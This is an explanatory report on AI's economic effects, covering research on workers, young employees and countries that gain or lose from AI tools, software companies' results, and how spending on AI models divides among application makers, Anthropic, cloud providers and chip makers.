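Investors still prefer teams. *VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They* (Walker, 2025) reports that two-person teams were the most common among start-ups that raised venture capital on Carta in 2025, and that solo founders received a disproportionately small share of the money. The funding gap may matter less if an AI agent replaces the first few employees, but a founder who wants to buy advertising or hire salespeople still needs cash.

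### What has happened to software companies

The large software companies are still growing, though investors have become nervous about some of them. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had revenue of $11.63 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 13 percent more than a year earlier. About 4 percentage points of that growth came from buying another company, according to *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The share price fell by more than 10 percent at one point after the results. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the fall to a weak forecast.

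Shares in ServiceNow, whose software manages requests and workflows inside companies, similarly fell 19 percent in October. Its revenue beat expectations, but its contracts were growing more slowly, which caused the fall according to Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*. Share prices reflect investors' fears, which can be wrong. Neither company's revenue has fallen, and large companies often grow more slowly as they age, with or without AI.

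Investors worry partly because business software companies usually charge per user. If a customer's agents do the work of ten clerks, the customer may need ten fewer subscriptions, even if it keeps the software and uses it more. Liu cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents could disrupt up to $234 billion of spending on business applications by 2030, about a fifth of the total. Salesforce and others have begun to offer prices based on how many conversations or actions an agent completes.

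Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, already charges by use, and its revenue rose 43 percent in the same quarter. Agents that search a company's records give Snowflake more use to charge for. But its gross margin on products, the share of product sales left after the direct cost of providing them, fell from 76 to 72.6 percent, partly because AI tasks are less profitable.

Revenue has fallen even at some vendors that sell AI. C3.ai sold AI applications to large companies well before coding agents existed, but its quarterly revenue fell about 29 percent, to $53.2 million. It has stopped selling those applications separately and now sells a tool that customers use to build their own.

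## Which workers and countries have gained from AI tools

An AI tool can narrow the gap between two people who do the same job and still widen the gap between their job and others. Suppose a new call-centre agent settles 2 complaints an hour and an experienced one settles 4. With an AI assistant, the new agent settles 3 and the experienced one 4.2, so the new agent's output rises from half of the experienced agent's to about 70 percent. But a hospital cleaner gains nothing from the assistant, and the call centre may stop hiring new agents. Researchers have found each of these patterns, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from comparing different groups of people.

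### Beginners and experts in the same job

The best-known evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant raised call-centre agents' productivity by 15 percent on average, and that the least experienced and least skilled gained most, according to *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026). Callers tend to have similar problems, so an assistant can often suggest to a beginner what an expert would have said. The working paper also cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and helped weaker writers most.

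Early evidence from programming looked similar. In trials of GitHub Copilot at three companies, the tool had little effect on experienced developers, while newer and lower-ranking staff were more likely to use it, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers couldn't see the code, so they couldn't judge the quality of the beginners' extra work.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied the maintainers of popular open-source projects. GitHub gave Copilot free to maintainers whose projects ranked above a cut-off in a secret ranking, while others had to pay $10 a month. The researchers compared developers just either side of the cut-off, whose projects should be much alike. Those who qualified for free access devoted 5.4 percentage points more of their activity to coding, up from about 44 percent, and 10 points less to project management, such as sorting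 fault reports and reviewing other people's changes. The shift was larger among developers with fewer followers, fewer GitHub awards or less time on the site.

These effects seem implausibly large. GitHub didn't tell developers that they qualified, and only about 16 percent of those just inside the cut-off ever used Copilot, compared with 10 percent of those just outside. Even if the 16 percent had started with an average workload and had all stopped doing any project management, the group's average would have fallen by only 6.5 points, not 10. Some other difference between the two groups probably contributed.

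The study also measures how developers divided their activity, which is weak evidence of how much they produced or earned. Developers with free access tried more programming languages, and those languages were associated with salaries about $1,683 a year higher. Hoffmann and colleagues subtract the price of Copilot from this figure and multiply the result by 300,000 developers to get $468 million a year. But the salary figure is a difference in pay between people who already use those languages, and nobody observed the developers in the study getting a raise.

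### Who gained from AI-written code

By contrast, Daniotti et al. (2026) found in *Who is using AI to code?* that only experienced developers became more productive. They examined more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries from 2019 to 2024. GitHub's public records don't show which code AI wrote, so they trained a program to recognise it using examples of AI-written and human-written code.

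The human examples were mostly functions, short self-contained pieces of code, that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For each one, the researchers had one AI model describe in English what the function did and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions did nearly the same job, so the program had to learn differences in style. Given a randomly chosen human function and a randomly chosen AI function, the program would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96 percent of the time.

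By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29 percent of new functions by US developers in the programming language Python. In a comparison of each developer's output across quarters with more and less AI use, going from no AI to 29 percent was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in commits. The rise was 6.2 percent among experienced developers, and there was no statistically significant change among early-career developers. Yet beginners used AI more, for 37 percent of their code compared with 27 percent for the most experienced group.

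Experienced developers also began combining packages in ways they had not tried before, which suggests that AI helped them move into unfamiliar work. Daniotti et al. suspect that experience helps developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes faster. This explanation fits the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found inside companies.

The comparison could exaggerate the benefit of AI, because a developer may use more of it in a quarter that would have been busy anyway. But errors in identifying AI-written code make the estimated benefit too small. Commits are also a poor measure of a beginner's progress, since someone who used to save ten small attempts at a problem may now save one that works. The data also end before coding agents arrived in 2025.

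The two GitHub studies conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the Copilot study maintained a popular project, so even its "lower-ability" developers were accomplished programmers who could presumably tell when a suggestion was wrong, which many of the early-career developers in the other study could not. The company trials also included beginners, but they usually have colleagues who check their code before it does any harm.

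A trial in Kenya suggests that judgement matters outside programming as well. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports on 640 small-business owners, some of whom were given an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The adviser made no difference to performance on average, because owners whose businesses were already doing well improved and those who were struggling did worse. An owner who asks how to raise sales may get ten plausible suggestions and have to judge which would help the shop and which would harm it, a much harder choice than a call-centre agent faces with a suggested answer to a billing question.

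None of these studies measured wages, and beginners' pay may not catch up even where their output does. If anyone can do good work with the assistant, good work is weaker evidence of talent, and employers have less reason to offer higher pay to the person who produced it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The effect of AI tools on hiring could matter more to beginners than any help the tools give them once they have a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

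Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

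Older workers showed no similar gap, and the most exposed jobs still grew by about 4 percent across all ages. Firms seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed the ones they had. This agrees with Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced hiring of technical staff but not their total number.

Employment effects also seem to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where users mostly work with the model, young people's employment held steady or rose, and workers over 40 did slightly better than they otherwise would have. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks, while older workers' employment grew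 faster in those that depend on experience.

Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. The figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software development, but they show no sign that experienced staff got a large raise when their employers hired fewer beginners.

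### Is AI the cause?

Several other things happened around the time ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, making it more expensive for companies to expand. A change in US tax law that year stopped them from deducting the full cost of software development at once. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

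| Held constant | Change in employment, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates do little to explain the gap. The jobs most sensitive to them are in fields such as construction, where AI can do little of the work, and the gap kept widening after rates fell. But the sensitivity figures come from before 2020 and mainly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much higher rates affected office work in 2022.

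The tax change mainly affected technology companies and people who write software. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out either group, the gap stayed about the same size, so neither the tax change nor a slump in technology hiring can explain most of it.

Earlier over-hiring explains more of the decline. By mid-2020, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, as office workers kept their jobs and others lost theirs. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13, lost by November 2022, undid the pandemic gain. The other 17 took them below their 2018 and 2019 position, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

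Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and the 8-point gap that remains with all three controls could be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is also best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If that is why graduates are losing out, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The gap also appears in occupations where few people have degrees, which poor teaching at universities would not explain.

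The timing is evidence against AI as the cause of the early part of the decline. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that, after allowing for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. This is plausible, since few companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release.

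The payroll figures may not apply to the whole country, because the sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs reached 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true figure could be zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to small new companies, which ADP's sample largely misses.

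The fall in hiring of young office workers is well established, but 19 percent is probably too high for the economy as a whole. AI is a plausible cause of much of the decline since 2024, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

Young women may have lost more than young men, because women of every age work in occupations more exposed to AI. Young women's employment fell more steeply in the payroll data. Among young people in the most exposed jobs, employment fell about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, a sharper decline than in other states. Those states also differ in many other ways, including how many technology companies they have.

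### Job advertisements and freelance work

Malo and colleagues cite research on job advertisements showing that the market for junior software developers has weakened. Demand for programmers grew for decades after compilers made their work cheaper, so a weak market for beginners breaks with that history, though it may be temporary. Job advertisements reflect the general state of hiring as well as the effects of AI. They may also be getting less reliable, because employers who can write an advertisement in seconds may advertise more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill.

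Freelance work may respond to AI sooner than employment does, because a company that no longer needs a translator or a small script can just stop ordering. Malo and colleagues cite a study by Demirci and co-authors (2025) that found weaker demand for freelance work that is easy to automate than for work that needs manual skills. The fall in active buyers at Fiverr is consistent with this, but the much smaller decline at Upwork shows that not all freelancers have fared the same.

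When a shopkeeper uses a chatbot to write a product description instead of paying a freelancer $50, the freelancer loses $50 and the shopkeeper saves nearly that much. Data on freelance income would include the loss but not the saving. If the shopkeeper then uses the chatbot to describe 200 products that never had descriptions, the total benefit is larger, but the freelancer gets none of it. Part of what looks like a collapse in demand can therefore be a transfer from one small business to another.

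### Which countries use AI, and for what

The United States led in AI-written code at the end of 2024, but some other countries were close. Daniotti et al. estimate that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, and 20 percent in India. Use was lower in China and Russia, where OpenAI and Anthropic block access. Chinese programmers also use a domestic alternative to GitHub, so the study may have missed some of their AI use.

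Fan and Nguyen looked at many more countries and all kinds of work. They used five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic had matched each conversation to a task from a list of occupations, and the last three samples also gave the country. To estimate the time saved, Claude judged how long a task would take a person with and without AI:

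| Task | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software | 3.54 hours | 18 minutes | 3.24 hours |
| Help students with coursework | 2.82 hours | 18 minutes | 2.52 hours |
| Write press releases | 1.54 hours | 15 minutes | 1.30 hours |
| Answer customers' questions | 0.35 hours | 3 minutes | 0.29 hours |

They then asked whether the savings went to well-paid or badly paid occupations, using an index adapted from research on health inequality:

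ACI = (2/μ) × Σ g(R − ½)e

For each occupation, g is its share of the time saved, e is its share of employment, and R is its pay rank within the country, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Σ means the sum over all occupations, and μ is the sum of g × e. The index is zero if the time savings favour neither high-paid nor low-paid occupations, and positive if they favour high-paid ones.

Suppose food workers, office administrators and programmers each make up a third of the workforce, and receive 10, 20 and 70 percent of the time saved. The administrators are in the middle of the ranking, so their share doesn't affect the index. The programmers' share raises the index by more than the food workers' share lowers it, and the result is 0.4.

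The index was positive in nearly every country. In February 2026, it was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the gains are spread fairly broadly in rich countries and go almost entirely to a small professional group in poor ones.

Some of that difference comes from the makeup of each country's workforce rather than how people use AI. Professionals make up 23 percent of American workers and receive 84 percent of the time saved. If they received all of it, the US index would rise only to about 0.53, because so many Americans hold professional jobs. In Tanzania, where fewer than 5 percent of workers are professionals, the same pattern of use gives an index close to 1. The lower American index therefore doesn't mean that an American cleaner is much more likely to benefit from Claude than a Tanzanian one.

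Privacy rules may also make AI use look more concentrated than it is in countries with few users. Anthropic doesn't publish a task for a country if too few conversations there involve it. If a small country has hundreds of conversations about code and a handful each about farming, shopkeeping and nursing, the data may show only the code. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three dates and full pay records, every published conversation belonged to a single occupational group.

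### Are the gains spreading?

Claude's users are doing a wider range of work. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share of conversations worldwide about computing and mathematics fell by 4.9 percentage points, while the share about education rose by 4.1 points and sales by 2.7. As use moved towards lower-paid work, the average US wage in the occupations Claude helped with fell by 5.5 percent, to $77,845.

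The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. Part of the change may reflect Claude's user base, which used to have a larger share of programmers than those of other chatbots. Growing use can also push more tasks over the privacy threshold, which would make a country's use look broader even if nobody changed how they used Claude.

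The index fell slightly faster in countries where English is an official language, but the difference was only about 0.004 every three months. Fan and Nguyen suggest that AI models have more information about a country's laws, school courses and business practices when people write about them in English. For example, a teacher in Senegal might have to rewrite an AI-generated lesson plan to fit the national curriculum, while a teacher in Kenya might not. But the study does not test how good the models' answers are.

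### Time saved is not income

Fan and Nguyen value the time saved by AI at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined output of 86 countries. The share is 4.2 percent of output in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income ones and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. High-income countries account for 96 percent of the total, partly because Fan and Nguyen value each hour at local wages. An hour saved in Switzerland is therefore worth many times as much in their estimate as one saved in Uganda, even if both people do the same thing with it.

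The total depends on an estimate that people have 800 million conversations a week across all AI models. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of users, so Fan and Nguyen based the estimate on web traffic and a guess at Claude's market share. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The total leaves out businesses that connect their own programs to a model, and all of China.

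Even a perfect count of hours saved would not measure anyone's income. Suppose an architect earning $60 an hour saves three hours on a report, which is counted as a gain of $180. The architect might use the time to design something for another client, check the report for mistakes, or go home early. If the firm charges by the hour, the client may get the $180 as a smaller bill. And if the architect would never have written the report without AI, no time was saved, though the report may still be worth something.

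The estimate is better evidence of who uses AI than of who has become richer, because Fan and Nguyen leave out what users pay for AI and any jobs that disappear. They also leave open whether workers or their employers will end up with the gains.

### The US labour share and productivity

If AI were already moving large amounts of income from workers to owners, the shift should eventually show up in national accounts. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, International Business Times reported in December. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026).

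The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, after adjusting both for the same prices. If output per hour rises by 2.1 percent in a year and hourly pay by 1.1 percent, a labour share of 50 percent falls to about 49.5 percent. The cause could be AI, but it could equally be weaker bargaining power, higher profit margins or the shift of sales towards superstar firms, which was already lowering the US labour share before ChatGPT existed.

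The labour share can also fall because of how statisticians measure it. They count only employees' pay, so when a programmer quits a salaried job to start a one-person company, that income no longer counts towards the labour share, even if it pays for the same hours of work. They also measure the share against gross income, which includes the money that covers wear and tear on machines. Chips go out of date quickly, so a boom in data centres raises that part of income and lowers the share going to pay, whether or not profits are high.

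Productivity growth of 2.1 percent was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so it isn't evidence of a recent acceleration. But it doesn't show that AI has had no effect, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. Daniotti et al. estimate that AI-assisted coding added $23 billion to $38 billion a year to the value of US code by the end of 2024. That is about 0.1 percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy, much too small to see in a quarterly figure. Other uses of AI and newer tools have surely added more.

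A company that spends six months teaching its staff to use agents may get less done in the meantime, which would lower measured productivity before raising it. Free or cheaper services can be worth a lot to users but add little to measured output. To separate AI's effect from everything else, economists would need to compare the prices, profits and wages of firms or industries that were similar before some adopted it, over several years.

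## Who keeps the money spent on AI models

Part of what firms save by using AI goes to the companies that supply it. A customer often buys from an application company, which pays a model company, which rents machines from a cloud provider, which buys chips. Each supplier keeps some of the money, and those in the layer that is hardest to replace are in the best position to charge more.

### From the application to the chip maker

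Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a contract-review program, and the program's maker spends $40 of that on Anthropic's Claude models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. Suppose also that Anthropic's cloud provider spends half of what it receives on chips, and that the chip maker has the 73 percent gross margin that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

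| | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Anthropic | $40 | $23 | $17 |
| Cloud provider | $23 | $11.50 | $11.50 |
| Chip maker | $11.50 | $3.10 | $8.40 |

The last $3.10 goes to chip factories and other suppliers. The amounts in the right-hand column aren't profits, because each company still has to pay staff and other costs out of them. The table also leaves out the law firm's gain, which is whatever the program is worth to it beyond $100.

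Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, published on 26 October 2026, and its later amendments give the best view of the middle of this chain. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic* describe the third-quarter results, which the amended filing added. The first-quarter figures for compute and adjusted margin follow from the half-year totals.

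| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin, which was 10 percent for the first half as a whole, excludes the cost of giving employees shares and matching their donations to charity. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it costs the other owners, who then own a smaller part of the company.

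### What the compute bill pays for

It would be wrong to read the 48 cents as the cost of answering customers' requests. Sacra points out that the compute figure also covers other spending, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is closer to the cost of serving customers, was only $2.4 billion in the first half, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is 15 percent of revenue, against 55 percent for all compute. Most of the other 40 percent presumably went on training and research. (Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, but the filing's total for all compute was $8.9 billion, so that figure must include something else.)

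The 85 cents of each dollar that Anthropic keeps after serving its customers is weaker evidence of power over its prices than it seems, because it leaves out at least part of what the company pays to have its models sold. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which charge Anthropic a fee. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half. That increase is larger than Anthropic's total cost of revenue, so the company must count at least some of the fees elsewhere. If it counts all of them elsewhere, it keeps no more than 69 cents of each dollar after paying them.

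Cloud marketplaces' fees look high. If the marketplaces brought in 44 percent of sales in the first half too, their fees were more than a third of what customers paid there, compared with Apple's standard 30 percent on apps. But the marketplace fees may also cover some of the computing, which Apple's commission does not.

### The owners of scarce machines

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar went to compute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had not booked enough machines in advance and spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which a filing describes as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. When demand for Claude jumped, owners of spare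 machines could charge a premium for them.

Anthropic has responded by committing to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest by 2045. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculates this estimate of yearly revenue by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. The $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from September would take 87 percent of a year's revenue at that rate, so the company is relying on further rapid growth.

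Much of that money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the machines, while most of its customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future service. If demand for AI falls short, the cloud companies still get paid and Anthropic's shareholders take most of the loss, at least until the company runs through its cash, investments and available credit, which totaled $146.6 billion.

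OpenAI is in a weaker position. In the third quarter, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). It therefore spent more than two dollars for each dollar it received. In 2025, it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors are paying for a good part of what OpenAI's users get, and they may eventually stop.

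The companies that supply chips and computing earn much more than the model companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made an operating profit of $36.0 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, a margin of 63 percent. Those figures are a year old, and Amazon and Google now design their own chips, which Anthropic uses. That should put some pressure on Nvidia's prices. AWS's margin of 37 percent in 2024 was also far above what the model companies earn now. Part of AWS's margin is the normal return on data centres. That explains less of Nvidia's margin, because other companies own the factories that make its chips.

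### How prices fall

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The average rate would produce a 47-fold drop in 18 months, but this drop was 750-fold, so some abilities are getting cheaper much faster than others.

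Few customers see their bills fall like that, because they move to better models and give them more to do. Anthropic's customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it as they did then. A customer who needs only what last year's best model could do saves nearly all of the old price, while one who always buys the newest model may pay as much as before and gain from better work instead.

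Competition gives suppliers a reason to pass falling costs on to customers. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, moving work between them as new models come out, and that OpenAI has cut prices aggressively to attract developers. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5 percent of its second-quarter sales. This figure understates users' gains because it doesn't count improvements in models whose prices stayed the same.

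Open-weight models limit what sellers can charge for work that doesn't need the best model. The strongest ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting companies such as Fireworks sell access to it. Any firm with suitable machines can offer the same model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its own coding model on an earlier version of Kimi, so it pays Anthropic for less of its users' work.

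Few people can run such a model themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good laptop has.

Distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, also helps rivals catch up. A developer can ask a leading model a million questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs far less than working out how to produce them itself. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models' output to build competitors, but distillation isn't illegal in itself.

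In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), a US official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, some of today's low prices come from copying that the leading companies are trying to stop. Successful copying would also give those companies less reason to pay for the next model, or more reason to keep it to themselves.

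### What keeps new suppliers out

Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can try. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute in six months, not counting the cost of serving customers. A newcomer would have to spend on that scale before its first sale, though it could start from an open-weight model if it accepted staying behind the leaders.

A few companies also own most of the machines. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). All four develop AI models. More data centres should eventually make compute less scarce and lower its price, so this spending could help users even though it concentrates ownership of the machines.

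Contracts commit Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Both companies own part of Anthropic, sell Claude to their cloud customers and offer competing models. Anthropic warns in its filing that they may put their own computing needs first, and that they can see its prices when it sells through their marketplaces. If Amazon's own models take customers from Claude, Amazon loses some marketplace fees and some of the value of its Anthropic shares, but it still collects the minimum payments.

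### Will one company win?

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models, like other software, have a very high fixed cost and a low marginal cost, so their market tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among less capable models, because those cost much less to train.

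In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading companies but named two dangers. One company might get so far ahead that the others cannot catch up, or companies might use control of one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, to gain an advantage in another.

Anthropic's accounts support their description of costs. It spent 15 percent of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and 55 percent on compute overall. If two companies of that size merged and trained one set of models instead of two, they could save billions of dollars a year.

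No single company has taken over the market for AI models. OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, at $13.1 billion against $4.6 billion, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with $17 billion against about $10 billion. An early lead evidently gave OpenAI little protection from a rival with a better product for programmers. The market is still concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August, when the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year.

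Low profits are weaker evidence of lasting competition than they seem. OpenAI may be losing money because rivals hold its prices down, or because it expects one company to dominate the market and is spending heavily to be that company. In the second case, users would get cheap AI for a few years and then pay more. A better test would be what happens to prices when a leading company drops out or falls well behind, but none has done so yet.

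The strongest argument that one company could still come to dominate the market is that AI may speed up AI research. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic says it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. A company that reached that point well before its rivals could get far ahead of them, even with fewer customers. If several companies reach it within months of each other, as they have with most advances so far, the effect on competition would be much smaller.

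The evidence for the second danger, control across layers, is stronger. Cloud companies own stakes in Anthropic, and model companies have begun to compete with their customers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook could switch because OpenAI sells a comparable model. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, Spellbook would have had to keep buying from its competitor.

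### Who may use the strongest models

At Anthropic's published prices, its strongest models are too expensive for some uses. In the autumn of 2026, according to Sacra, a million tokens of input cost $2 with Sonnet 5.5, $4 with Opus 5.5 and $10 with Fable 5.1, and output cost five times as much as input. An agent that reads a million tokens of a company's code and writes 200,000 would cost $4 with Sonnet, $8 with Opus and $20 with Fable. The difference matters little to a bank, but a solo founder who runs the agent 500 times a month would pay $10,000 with Fable instead of $2,000 with Sonnet.

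Large customers can also pay less than the published price. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers lower rates to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years, a commitment that small firms usually can't risk. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each over the past year, while its roughly 40 million other customers spent an average of about $230.

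Some restrictions on access are for safety and are unrelated to price. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hospital's security team and a criminal might send identical requests to find the weak points in the hospital's network, so the company tries to check who is asking.

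Vetting also gives some legitimate users an advantage over others. A security firm with access to Mythos can offer work that a rival without it can't match. A two-person firm may find it harder than a large one to prove it is trustworthy, though Anthropic hasn't published figures on whom it turns away. The case for vetting is still strong where one misuse could harm thousands of people, but vetting means that not everyone can have the same tool.

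Developers of open-weight models can't vet users, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back. Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Everyone gets the same model, but defenders lose some useful abilities along with attackers.

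The leading companies also have models that no customer can use. In October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. A company may hold back a model because it hasn't finished testing it, or because serving it would take too many machines. The company's own researchers can still benefit from the model before anyone else does.

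On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which slightly reduces its head start.

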